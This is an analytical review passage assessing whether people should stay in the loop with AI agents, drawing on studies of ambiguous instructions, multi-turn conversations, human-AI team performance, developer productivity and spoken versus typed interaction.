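Vague wording can do as much harm as leaving something out. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, turned 750 short programming exercises into 2,250 ambiguous ones by removing the goal, removing a constraint, or replacing a precise term with a loose one such as "clean up". In a separate comparison, GPT-4o solved 89% of clear exercises and 9% of ambiguous ones, and the loose terms hurt it most. Vagueness did far less damage in the CLARITI work, where it cut success on 700 issues from 43.8% to 23.7%. Some of the gap arises because the two teams removed different things. But an agent fixing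 a real program can also search the code for what the user left out, which it can't do with a short exercise.

Li and colleagues also let eleven agents question a scripted user. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing constraints. Of two coding tools running GPT-5, Codex recovered 75% and Aider only 40%. If similar models differ this much, then whether an incomplete instruction causes trouble depends a good deal on how developers set up the agent.

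Larger projects are harder. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building 480 programs from scratch. The researchers condensed each program's detailed requirements document, which averaged nearly 6,800 tokens (words or parts of words), into a vague request of about 280. Agents could ask a simulated product manager 16 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, recovering about 70% of the hidden requirements and passing 38.2% of the tests. GPT-5.5 recovered slightly more requirements but passed slightly fewer tests.

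Peng and colleagues varied the number of questions that one model, GLM-5.1, could ask on a 50-project subset. It passed 22.9% of tests when allowed 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24, although it uncovered more of the requirements with each increase. They then put ready-to-run examples of correct behaviour into the model's workspace. The pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though the model could already get the same examples by asking. Having something to check its work against apparently helped the model more than hearing more about what the user wanted.

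### When the details come one at a time

People supply details gradually in conversation, and models have handled this badly. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in May 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues cut complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one example, the user asked for a 35-minute playlist, then mentioned Taylor Swift, then Maroon 5, and only later said how many minutes each should get.

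Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it complete. When all the pieces were in a single prompt, models kept 95% of their original score, so the loss came from spreading the information over several turns. Typically a model guessed at what was missing, offered a full solution too early and kept building on it after later details had shown it to be wrong. Its best runs were only somewhat worse than with the complete instruction, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled.

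In early 2026, Laban's team retested the effect on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average drop of 33%, though some models dropped only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Models have improved since then, so the loss may be smaller now.

This is weaker evidence against the lab than it first appears. Laban and colleagues found that clarifying along the way produced worse results than giving a complete instruction, but premise 3 says users can't write a complete instruction. They did not test a user who asks for a playlist, says nothing else and leaves. According to *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), their simulated users also let the model's wrong assumptions pass without correcting them, which a person in the loop is supposed to prevent.

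The lab could reasonably count the drop as support for its complaint that developers neglect collaboration. The drop may be fixable without a new interface, though. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used ordinary turn-based conversation and trained small models to perform over several turns at 92% to 100% of the level they reached when given everything at once.

### The simulated user already knows

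Researchers made each vague task in these experiments by hiding parts of a complete one, so the simulated users already have the missing answers and always reply clearly to a suitable question. This is a fair model of the manager who forgot to mention the new boundaries, but it leaves out the other two reasons.

In the CLARITI work, Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as unanswerable if the full issue did not contain the answer. Suppose an agent asks, "Should returns count as sales?", and a real manager replies that nobody had thought about it. That might be the most valuable question of the day, but it would count as unanswerable. The loose terms in ClarEval come closer to the second reason, since people who say "clean up" often can't define it, but there too the scripted user already has a precise meaning.

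Evidence on the third reason is thinner. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people hand over long tasks to AI and to colleagues, recommends that AI systems produce rough drafts to agree on the outcome with the user. Brooks proposed the same remedy, but a design recommendation can't show how much it would improve results. Anthropic's records of actual use suggest that programmers leave many decisions open, because Claude Code often stopped to offer them a choice between approaches. They seldom interrupted it to change the requirements, but interruptions don't capture people who change their minds after seeing a finished draft, when the work has already stopped.

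*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites evidence that models can do worse when users revise what they want over successive turns. If so, turn-based models give the least help to users who change their minds, who also have the best reason to stay in the loop. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to study people doing their own work, without an answer key, and ask them to judge the results.

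### Work that people can specify

In its July essay, Thinking Machines accepts that autonomous AI can advance rapidly in chess and mathematics, because the goal is fixed and people can state it, and because these fields contain no hidden knowledge, since the rules are universal and everyone can see the board. Everywhere else, it writes, "intelligence alone is not enough".

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits the exception. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after finding it with Claude. The hypothesis describes how prime numbers are distributed and dates from 1859, so the goal had been clear for well over a century. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so its correctness didn't depend on anyone's taste.

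Yet a person was in the loop for part of the work. Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The task was already fully specified, so Alpöge had no forgotten requirement to supply. People can evidently contribute to such a task as long as they see something the model misses. This reason for staying involved is separate from premise 3 and less durable, since it no longer applies once the model overtakes them.

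The second test comes from commercial software. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Nobody could have written out in advance everything that so much code does, but this wasn't necessary because the old program served as the specification, which Claude could consult when it was unclear how Bun should treat an odd case.

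Bun does not obviously meet the lab's second condition. Its code must embody years of decisions, many of them tacit at the time. Those decisions no longer needed explaining because the code already recorded them in a form that a machine could read and run. So the exception extends beyond chess and mathematics to any task where earlier work can answer the questions that the instruction leaves open. The agents that Peng and colleagues tested also had to recreate existing programs, but without access to the originals, and none passed even 40% of the tests on the full set.

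Some paid work can be fully specified in advance, such as moving old software to a new system or fixing a bug that a test already exposes. Reconciling accounts with bank statements and updating last month's report with this month's figures come close. Together, these tasks must take up a great many office hours. Designing a new product or settling the terms of a merger is much harder to specify, because part of the job is to work out what the client wants. Most occupations include some of each kind of work, so it makes more sense to ask about tasks than about whole jobs.

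None of the researchers above measured how working time divides between the two. Laban and colleagues cite studies of chat logs in which incomplete instructions are common, which supports the claim that first instructions often leave out something that matters. But an agent may be able to look up what is missing or ask for it at the start, so the studies don't establish that users in *most* real work can't walk away.

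An old specification can also mislead. Last year's sales report would show an agent nearly everything about the layout, categories and level of detail the manager likes. But it would also include last year's regional boundaries, which have since changed. Unless the company recorded the change somewhere the agent could look, only a person would know to object.

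## Does working together give better results than letting the AI finish alone?

A manager who knows that the regional boundaries have changed has good reason to tell the agent writing the sales report once. Staying involved throughout won't necessarily make the report better, because people also make mistakes and misjudge drafts, and their involvement takes time.

Researchers have mostly studied whether people do better with AI than without it, and on average they do. But Thinking Machines Lab is arguing against leaving the work to the AI, so its case depends on whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone, which far fewer experiments have tested.

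### Better than either one alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each had measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To compare tests with different scoring, they used Hedges' *g*, which (leaving aside a correction for small samples) is

$$g=\frac{\text{mean score of human-AI pairs}-\text{mean score of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

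Human-AI pairs did better than people working alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever partner was better alone, with an effect size of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In the average experiment, the stronger partner working alone would have given better results.

In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, *g* was −0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it was +0.19. The creation figure comes from only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Which partner was stronger mattered even more. When people alone beat the AI, working together raised the better score by 0.46, and when the AI alone beat people, working together lowered it by 0.54.

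These findings both support and weaken Thinking Machines' case. Writing a report or a program is a creation task, which favours collaboration. But the pairs lost most where the AI was already stronger than the human, and models keep getting stronger.

The loss also appeared with generative AI. Those experiments had left open whether it was limited to older systems, because most of their AI was not generative and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers, which gave them 1,955 results from 420 papers by 26 October. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also measured the AI alone, and in those the pairs fell short of the better partner by 0.35 (interval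 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

Agents can misread papers, but a second agent from a different developer rechecked the numbers from 30 of them and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. A bigger limitation is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments must have used models well behind those of late 2026. The results also vary widely between experiments, so the average of −0.35 is weak evidence about any particular job.

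Pairs did better when people and AI took separate parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a finding to investigate further, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Dividing the work also differs from the arrangement Thinking Machines describes. Someone who writes a report's introduction while the AI draws the charts isn't correcting the AI as it works.

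### How a person can make the result worse

The 2024 analysis includes three experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI on different tasks. Participants saw the AI's answer and then gave the final one. Two of the three show how much the person matters:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Both together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
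| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The pair's accuracy equals the AI's accuracy, plus the share of answers that people correct, minus the share that they change from right to wrong. In the hotel review task, people made four more answers wrong per hundred than they corrected. In the bird task, they corrected 17 more per hundred than they made wrong, so they must have caught at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people's corrections improve the results least on the tasks where they most need help.

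The usual worry about working with AI is over-reliance, or accepting its suggestions without checking them. Someone who accepted every suggestion about the birds would have scored 73%, eight points below what people scored unaided. Someone who did the same with the hotel reviews would also have scored 73%, but that is better than the participants did. When a person has the last word on each answer, deferring to the AI can lower the pair's score to the AI's own but no further. The pair can score below the AI only if the person overrules it when it is right, which researchers call under-reliance. So telling people to be more sceptical of AI will help some and harm others, depending on whether the person or the AI is better at the task.

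A person may also approve the AI's work without reading it, which leaves the work unchanged and adds a delay. This can do more damage than leaving the person out, because colleagues may assume somebody has checked the work and not check it themselves. An agent that asks permission for hundreds of small steps makes this more likely, and in Anthropic's usage data, many experienced programmers turned such requests off. The meta-analyses can't show how common it is to approve work without reading it, because they record how good the final answer was, not whether anyone read the AI's suggestion.

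Careful checking also takes time. In March, METR (2026) described a small simulation game about doing research with much more capable agents. Players spent all their time checking the work when a task was near the limit of what the agents could do, and trying to understand the results when it wasn't.

### Programmers with AI and without it

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers, who worked on 246 tasks in mature projects. The researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although both the developers and outside experts had expected AI to speed up the work.

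METR started a second trial that August with newer tools and 57 developers, and by the following February it had data on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals include no effect. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks developers were probably benefiting more from AI than in early 2025, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much more.

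METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours of their own active time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

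People did some of the work on both sides of all these comparisons, so neither the first trial nor the 1.8 is evidence about whether the developers should have stayed involved or let the AI finish alone. A better model could produce the 1.8 gain whether the person working with it contributed a lot or very little.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used company records to compare 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After a firm adopted agents, which wrote much of the code for people to check afterwards, its programmers produced 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But there was no statistically significant rise in the amount of work firms finished, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The time from submitting a change to merging it grew by 49%, according to UA.News' *Study*, and reviewers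 asked for revisions nearly twice as often.

Thinking Machines could take some encouragement from this. A reviewer who finds a problem only at the end has to work out what the agent did and send the work back, when an earlier comment might have prevented the problem. But working alongside the agent doesn't seem to clear the queue either. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on MIT and Wharton research on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Agents that wrote code with the developer in real time raised the number of lines by 741% and submitted changes by 65%, but software releases rose by only 20%. Releases are a crude measure, since one release can contain many improvements or few.

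### Agents built to collaborate

The AI tools used in the studies so far may not have been very good at collaborating. Several research groups have tried to build ones that collaborate better.

Developers usually train chatbots by rewarding each reply for how good it looks by itself. *CollabLLM* (2025) instead simulated how the conversation might continue after a reply and rewarded the model for replies that led to a good final result, so a question that seems unhelpful at the time can earn a high reward. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the comparison models, and people spent 10.4% less time. Those models were also chat assistants, so the study shows that training can make a model a better partner, but not that working with a partner gives better results than letting the AI finish alone.

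*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared collaborative agents with autonomous ones. A person and an agent shared a workspace, where either could edit the work or send a message at any time. They planned trips, analysed tables of data and wrote surveys of earlier research for scientific papers. Real users preferred the work of the best collaborative agents to that of autonomous agents 86% of the time for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for the surveys.

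This is the best evidence for the lab's view in any of these studies. Collaboration helped most in travel planning, which is also the task that depends most on preferences only the user knows. But users were judging work they had helped produce, and they may have rated it more highly for that reason. The models also date from 2024, and a current agent would probably make a better plan alone, though it might also be a better partner.

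When Shao and colleagues replaced the real users with simulated ones, the teams more often ran out of steps before finishing. With GPT-4o, the autonomous agent delivered 87% of its travel plans, and those plans scored 0.59 on average. The simpler of the two collaborative designs delivered 75%, with an average score of 0.64. If undelivered plans count as zero, the autonomous agent scores slightly higher, at 0.52 to 0.48. On data analysis with the same model, that collaborative design delivered less often than the autonomous agent, and the work it did deliver scored lower.

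*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) used the same environment for 38 archaeology problems. An agent working alone scored 0.71. With one simulated colleague, the score was 0.68 or 0.69, depending on the colleague's speciality. With two, it fell to 0.63, even though the larger team exchanged more messages and did more work. Helpful suggestions came up in discussion but didn't reach the final answer, or the agent misapplied them.

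Kotalwar and colleagues then made the teams agree in advance who knew what, which actions needed approval and who should give it. The three-member team's score rose by 0.13 to about 0.76, which is above the solo agent's, but the difference could be due to chance. The earlier loss isn't surprising, since the same model played every member of the team. The simulated archaeologist had different instructions from the agent but no field experience, whereas a real colleague might know something the model doesn't. The experiment is better evidence of how teams waste their members' contributions than of how much a real expert could contribute.

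It also matters when the person steps in. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper, and tested it with seven levels of human involvement, from none to approval of every stage. Human input at a few important decisions, such as choosing the hypothesis and designing the experiment, produced better papers than either extreme. However, as *Agon* (2026) points out, this input was scripted expert advice given at fixed points. Real supervisors get tired after many approvals and sometimes give bad advice.

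*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) varied how many times an agent could fail at a crafting task in a video-game world before it asked an expert. When the agent was making a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one failure to three cut the expert's share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%. Beyond three, the success rate dropped sharply because the agent got into situations it could not get out of alone. When it was making a wooden sword, a simpler task, the agent still succeeded every time with a limit of five.

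Interruptions can be brief. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes tests of agents that use websites for people. People spent about 24 seconds intervening in one case and 14 in another, and most of the delay came from the agent. Users were happier with a version that involved them only when necessary than with one they had to keep watching.

### Real work without a known answer

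Thinking Machines could reply that nearly all this evidence comes from turn-based tools and tasks with a known answer, so it doesn't test the situation the lab describes.

The point about known answers is strong. About 85% of the results in the 2024 meta-analysis came from decision tasks. When the task is to identify the species in a photograph, the right answer doesn't depend on what the participant wants, so the AI has no need to discover their wishes. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out any task that a person or an AI could not attempt alone, and a report that depends on what is in the manager's head is almost that kind of task. The finding that people lower the score when the AI is stronger therefore applies much more to questions of fact than to questions of what the user wants, where the AI can't be the stronger partner until it has learned the answer.

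Even so, knowing what you want doesn't mean knowing how to get it, and most jobs involve both. The manager is the authority on whether the report should count returned goods as sales, but may not know whether a fall in sales is statistically significant. A manager who stays in the loop to settle the first question may overrule the AI when it is right about the second.

For *Kolab* (2026), Hayati, Setiani and colleagues recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations, including an architect and a music producer, working on problems from their own jobs that had no answer key. The professionals worked for about 115 hours in total, using Claude and sometimes other AI tools. Of the 692 pieces of AI output they acted on, they used 65.9% unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. An agent working alone might have built its next steps on the roughly one-third that they modified or rejected.

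That makes a reasonable case for staying involved, but it isn't an experiment, so the figures don't show how the same projects would have turned out had Claude finished them alone. The professionals might have used something unchanged because it was good, or because they didn't look closely. Hayati and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the reactions. GPT-6 scored only 51.3% on F1, a measure of classification accuracy where 100% is perfect. A model that can't predict which of its contributions a person will reject will also have trouble identifying when to stop and ask.

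The evidence for the complaint about turn-based tools is weaker. In Shao's and Kotalwar's studies, people and agents could act whenever they liked, but they still lost work to poor communication. More structure helped Kotalwar's teams, with named people approving particular steps. Among the professionals in *Kolab*, those who did more of their work at the same time as the AI tended to be less satisfied with the collaboration, although the link was weak. None of these people could talk to a model that was watching and listening, so the results don't rule out a benefit from live speech and video. But they suggest that removing turns is not enough by itself to make people and agents work well together.

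### When a question is worth the time

Quality is only half of the matter, because the person's time has a price. An invented example shows how the two combine.

Suppose that a sales report depends on eight independent choices. The AI guesses five of them right with a probability of 0.95 each, and the other three with a probability of 0.70 each. The chance that all eight are right is

$$0.95^5\times0.70^3\approx0.27$$

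If the AI first asks the manager about the three doubtful choices, and the manager answers correctly, only the other five can go wrong. The chance of a fully correct report rises to $0.95^5\approx0.77$.

Asking takes six minutes of the manager's time, and each review of a draft takes $R$ minutes. Suppose also that the manager notices every wrong choice and that one round of corrections always fixes them all. The manager then reviews the report once if it is correct and twice if it isn't. Without questions, a second review is needed 73% of the time, so the manager spends an expected $1.73R$ minutes. With questions, the expected time is $6+1.23R$ minutes. Asking saves half a review on average, so it saves time overall only when a review takes more than about 12 minutes.

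| Length of one review | Expected time without asking | Expected time with asking |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes | 17 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 52 minutes | 43 minutes |

For the short report, the manager may as well let the AI guess. For the long one, six minutes of questions save about nine minutes overall. If a better model guessed the three doubtful choices right 90% of the time, asking would save time only for reviews longer than about 29 minutes. But people will also give better models bigger jobs, which take longer to review.

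This result depends heavily on the assumption that the manager notices every mistake. A manager who approves the first draft without reading it spends almost no time on review, so six minutes of questions would not save time. But the questions would reduce the number of reports that go out with at least one wrong choice from 73 in 100 to 23 in 100, a benefit that the time saved doesn't measure.

Now suppose that the manager can't answer any of the three questions before seeing a draft. Asking then adds six minutes however long a review takes, for an expected time of $6+1.73R$. Being able to answer one question doesn't help much, because a wrong guess on either of the others would still mean a second review. If the questions still took six minutes, asking them would save time only when a review took more than about 53 minutes.

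Brooks's remedy, a prototype, suits this case better. The AI could stop early and show the manager a rough version of only the three doubtful parts, which brings the manager into the loop during the work. If the manager can then settle all three, this saves half a review, just as good answers would have. For a 30-minute review, the rough version is worth showing if the manager can deal with it in less than about 15 minutes.

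## Does the feedback have to be live, spoken and seen?

A manager reviewing a draft of a sales report can type two lines under the worst chart, or talk to the agent while pointing at the screen. Both keep the manager in the loop, but Thinking Machines Lab's case for a new kind of model depends on talking and pointing being much better than typing.

Thinking Machines Lab's argument is about bandwidth, meaning how much information passes between the person and the model. A turn-based model receives only finished messages, so it gets no sign that the user hesitated, deleted a sentence or kept scrolling back to a chart. The lab compares this to trying to resolve a crucial disagreement by email.

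Most people would rather meet for that, but they also assign work by email and write comments on drafts all the time, and few would want to do all of it in meetings.

### What a conversation lacks

The lab's main source here is *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), which studies how people make sure they have understood each other. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara repeats the last words as a question, Alan confirms them, and only then does she answer. Although Alan had already said the words, he had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara understood it. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. It ends when both people believe they have understood each other well enough for what they are doing.

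People try to understand each other with as little joint effort as they can. Saying something half-formed and letting the listener help is often easier than working out a perfect sentence, especially for a speaker who isn't sure what the listener already knows. This is a good explanation of why people give AI incomplete instructions, and it is a reason to prefer live conversation, where a quick check takes almost no effort.

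Clark and Brennan describe a study of tutors who explained how to put a pump together. By telephone, the tutors made sure the student had found a part before saying where it went, but by keyboard they put both steps in one message. Clark and Brennan expected misunderstandings to be more common by keyboard and to take more work to clear up. A listener also shapes what the speaker says while the speaker is still talking, according to research that Clark and Krych (2004) review. A turn-based model can't show confusion until the speaker has finished the instruction.

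So far the source supports the lab. But the lab's note names only three properties that improve communication: copresence, simultaneity and what Clark and Brennan call cotemporality. They list eight:

| Property | Meaning | Face to face | Telephone | Live typed chat | Email |
|---|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Copresence | Both share the same surroundings | yes | | | |
| Visibility | They can see each other | yes | | | |
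| Audibility | They speak | yes | yes | | |
| Cotemporality | A message arrives as its sender produces it | yes | yes | yes | |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | yes | yes | | |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | yes | yes | yes | |
| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over a message | | | yes | yes |
| Revisability | The sender can change a message before sending it | | | | yes |

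A conversation in person has the first six properties but not the last two. Clark and Brennan don't rank the media, because each makes some things easier and others harder. A long pause is awkward in conversation, so people feel pushed to speak before they have thought. Nobody notices if an email took ten minutes to write. Listening is generally easier than reading, but complicated instructions may be easier to read.

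The chapter also describes a study of working groups in which people preferred to meet in person to negotiate and reach consensus, but preferred email for coordinating schedules, assigning tasks and reporting progress. This bears on the lab's analogy because much of what passes between a manager and an agent is assigning tasks and reporting progress. The case where the manager dislikes a chart and can't say why is more like a disagreement.

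The lab could answer that its model also takes in and produces text, so nobody has to give up the written record. That is fair, but the argument then becomes a case for adding speech and video to text, which is a more modest claim than that turn-taking is the bottleneck.

### How much faster is talking?

*Studies in Interactive Communication* (Chapanis and Overbey, 1974) describes a 1971 experiment at Johns Hopkins University on what it would be like to hold a conversation with a computer. The researchers paired 32 students and put the partners in separate rooms. One student in each pair had a problem to solve, such as finding the nearest doctor or assembling a trash can carrier. The other had the directory or the instructions, and stood in for an ideal computer that understood everything a person could.

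Pairs who spoke took 24.8 minutes on average, and pairs who typed took 49.9. The gap in speed of communication was much larger, at 105.5 words a minute against 14.2. But people who spoke also used far more words, 1,165 each on average against 325. Speech was 7.4 times as fast and took 3.6 times as many words, so the saving in time was only about

$$\frac{7.4}{3.6}\approx 2.1$$

This is a useful correction to the bandwidth argument. A wider channel carries more, but people use some of it for unnecessary words.

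Half the pairs in the experiment could interrupt each other at any time. In the other half, a student couldn't send anything until the partner gave up the channel. This restriction is close to the one the lab complains about in turn-based models. The freedom to interrupt had no significant effect on how long the problems took, though Chapanis and Overbey had expected one. Students who could interrupt sent more messages (56.4 on average against 35.9) and shorter ones, but used about the same number of words. Among pairs who spoke, those free to interrupt took longer (28.9 minutes against 20.7), though this difference could easily be due to chance.

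Each group had only eight pairs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Partners in both groups were unable to talk at the same time, which full-duplex models allow. The problems all had definite solutions, so nobody had to discover what they wanted. Even so, the experiment directly tested whether waiting for a turn slows people down, and the result doesn't support the lab's case.

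Speech also had an advantage in 1971 partly because the "computer" was a student at a typewriter, and a language model writes far faster. When one student spoke and the other typed, the time fell roughly midway between the two extremes. A user may therefore get much of the benefit by dictating to a model and reading its answers, which works well with a turn-based model.

The older evidence is weaker for video than for speech. Sellen (1995) found very little evidence that adding video to audio helps people with collaborative tasks, and cites a 1974 comparison of ten ways of communicating in which a voice channel was critical and video made no difference. The benefit of video depends on what the camera shows, though. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013) report in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* that pairs working on physical tasks communicate more easily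 and do better when they can see a common workspace.

That is a good reason to give a model a camera if it is helping someone repair a bicycle. For the sales report, the workspace is a file, which an agent can open. Watching the manager's screen would also show the agent which chart they are looking at. But most office screens are full of text, which the lab's model may have trouble reading. To save time, it does very little processing of images before they enter the main network, and The Decoder noted that this could make it worse at picking up such fine detail.

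### Talking to AI

People can now talk to actual models, and comparisons of speech with text have mostly favoured text. In *Say What?* (Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues, 2026), 919 programming students typed or dictated instructions to a model that then wrote the code. On the first of three problems, 52% of typed instructions worked the first time, compared with 35% of dictated instructions sent without editing. On the second, the figures were 58% and 38%. The gap on the third was smaller and could have been due to chance.

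The students chose whether to type or dictate, and 88.5% never tried dictation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The system also turned speech into text before the model received it, and several students who weren't native English speakers said they preferred to type. A model that takes in sound directly might avoid some transcription errors. Riegel and colleagues suggest that students who correct the transcript first may do as well as those who type. That would fit Clark and Brennan's point about revising a message, but it rests on about 30 students per problem, and editing was associated with a clear improvement only on the second problem.

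Models also seem to do worse when the conversation is spoken. *τ-Voice* (2026) tests voice agents on customer service tasks that text models have also attempted. In March, the best voice agent completed 51% of tasks with clear audio and 38% with background noise, varied accents and natural interruptions. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%. Most of that gap probably comes from thinking time, since GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason at length, completed 54%. The lab's background model is meant to solve this problem.

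Hearing a voice could still give a model useful clues that a transcript lacks, such as signs of doubt or impatience. *IHBench* (2026), a test of how voice agents recover after an interruption, gave the same models either the audio or a transcript, and none did better with the audio. Google's Gemini models did equally well with both, while nine configurations of open-weight models did about eight points better with the transcript.

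The lab's own results also give some reason to doubt that a wider channel gets more of the user's intentions into the model. On an instruction-following benchmark, its model scored 89.7% on the written version and 82.1% on the spoken one. All six rival configurations in the table also did better in writing. The two versions may not contain identical instructions, so the exact gaps mean little.

### Typing while the agent works

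A turn-based agent can take corrections during an hour-long task, because it works in many short steps and the agent harness can pass it a typed message between them. Suppose the manager sees that the first chart uses last year's regional boundaries and types a correction. The agent reads it when the current step ends, perhaps a minute later. That delay hardly matters for a report that takes an hour, but it would make live translation unworkable.

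An interaction model would receive the correction immediately, but it has to pass this on to the background model, which is writing the report. The background model must then stop, work out which charts are affected and redo them. So the lab's design removes the wait before the correction is received, but not the harder work of revising the charts.

Current agents are not very good at that part. *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use desktop software, grouped its collaborative tasks by what the user does. GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 both succeeded most often when the user gave concrete corrections to something already made. They did worse when the user interrupted mid-task, and worst when they needed to ask for missing information. Agents seem to struggle with interruptions because they have trouble keeping track of the work and repairing the plan, and hearing the user sooner would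 not fix that. For now, commenting on a draft looks like a safer way to correct an agent than interrupting it.

Giving instructions bit by bit in writing may also do less harm than it used to. *RealCLI* (2026) compares how command-line agents perform when they receive complete instructions and when they get them through interaction. Overall success differed by only 0.6 percentage points, whereas Laban and colleagues had found scores 39% lower when instructions came in pieces. Many individual outcomes did change, with 17.9% of matched trials going from failure to success and 18.5% from success to failure, but some of that would happen if the same agent tried the same task twice. Agents also typically made between 1.4 and 3.6 times as many tool calls with interaction, depending on the model.

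The manager can also reread a written plan, change one line, and forward it to the colleague who redrew the boundaries. Somebody would have to write down a spoken exchange before the manager could forward it.

The case for live speech is stronger when people can't describe what they want but know it when they see it. A manager could say "no, plainer" five times in a minute while the agent redraws a chart, but typing each remark would be tedious. This works only if the agent can redraw in seconds. Nearly all the studies above used problems with a known answer, so they don't test this kind of task.

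### Does it have to be part of the model?

The lab also argues that if live interaction is worth having, a model must learn it, and a dialogue harness will not do. It bases this on *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have worked best by a large margin. Building in human knowledge of a problem helps for a while, but as computation gets cheaper, a system that learned from more data with more computation does better. Speech recognition is one of Sutton's examples, so it is natural to expect that a learned system will also overtake a component built to detect when someone has stopped talking.

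But Sutton is arguing about the long run, and he gives no dates. Someone choosing a voice system this year needs to know which kind works better now, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Harness components are getting smarter. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes a separate module that judges what a speaker intends instead of just listening for silence. The system built around it had the highest interaction score of the systems compared, 0.933, on versions 1 and 1.5 of Full-Duplex-Bench, which the lab calls FD-bench. It took 0.625 seconds on average to respond. The lab reports 0.40 seconds for its own model, although nobody tested the two side by side. Sutton might not object to the module, since it learns from data, but it isn't part of the model that holds the conversation.

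The lab's own system also has two parts. Goedecke's blog post about the launch, *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, describes it as a larger version of existing full-duplex models with a proper reasoning model added. On a test of reasoning about spoken questions, switching on this background model raised the lab's score from 75.7% to 96.5%, almost level with the best rival. Goedecke thinks the lab probably added it both because it was an easy way to get impressive numbers and because any model fast enough for conversation must have some way to hand over hard problems.

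The split isn't quite a contradiction, because the interaction model decides for itself when to speak and when to hand something over, and the lab wanted to take those judgements away from the harness. The education company DeepLearning.AI makes this distinction in *Built-In Conversational Interactivity*, which compares the lab's design with a product that connects separate voice and reasoning models. That product doesn't learn its handovers, but its users can pair any voice model with any reasoning model. (DeepLearning.AI discloses that a related fund has invested in the product's maker.) Still, people at the lab chose to use two models and decided what should pass between them. If Sutton is right, a single model should eventually do both jobs.

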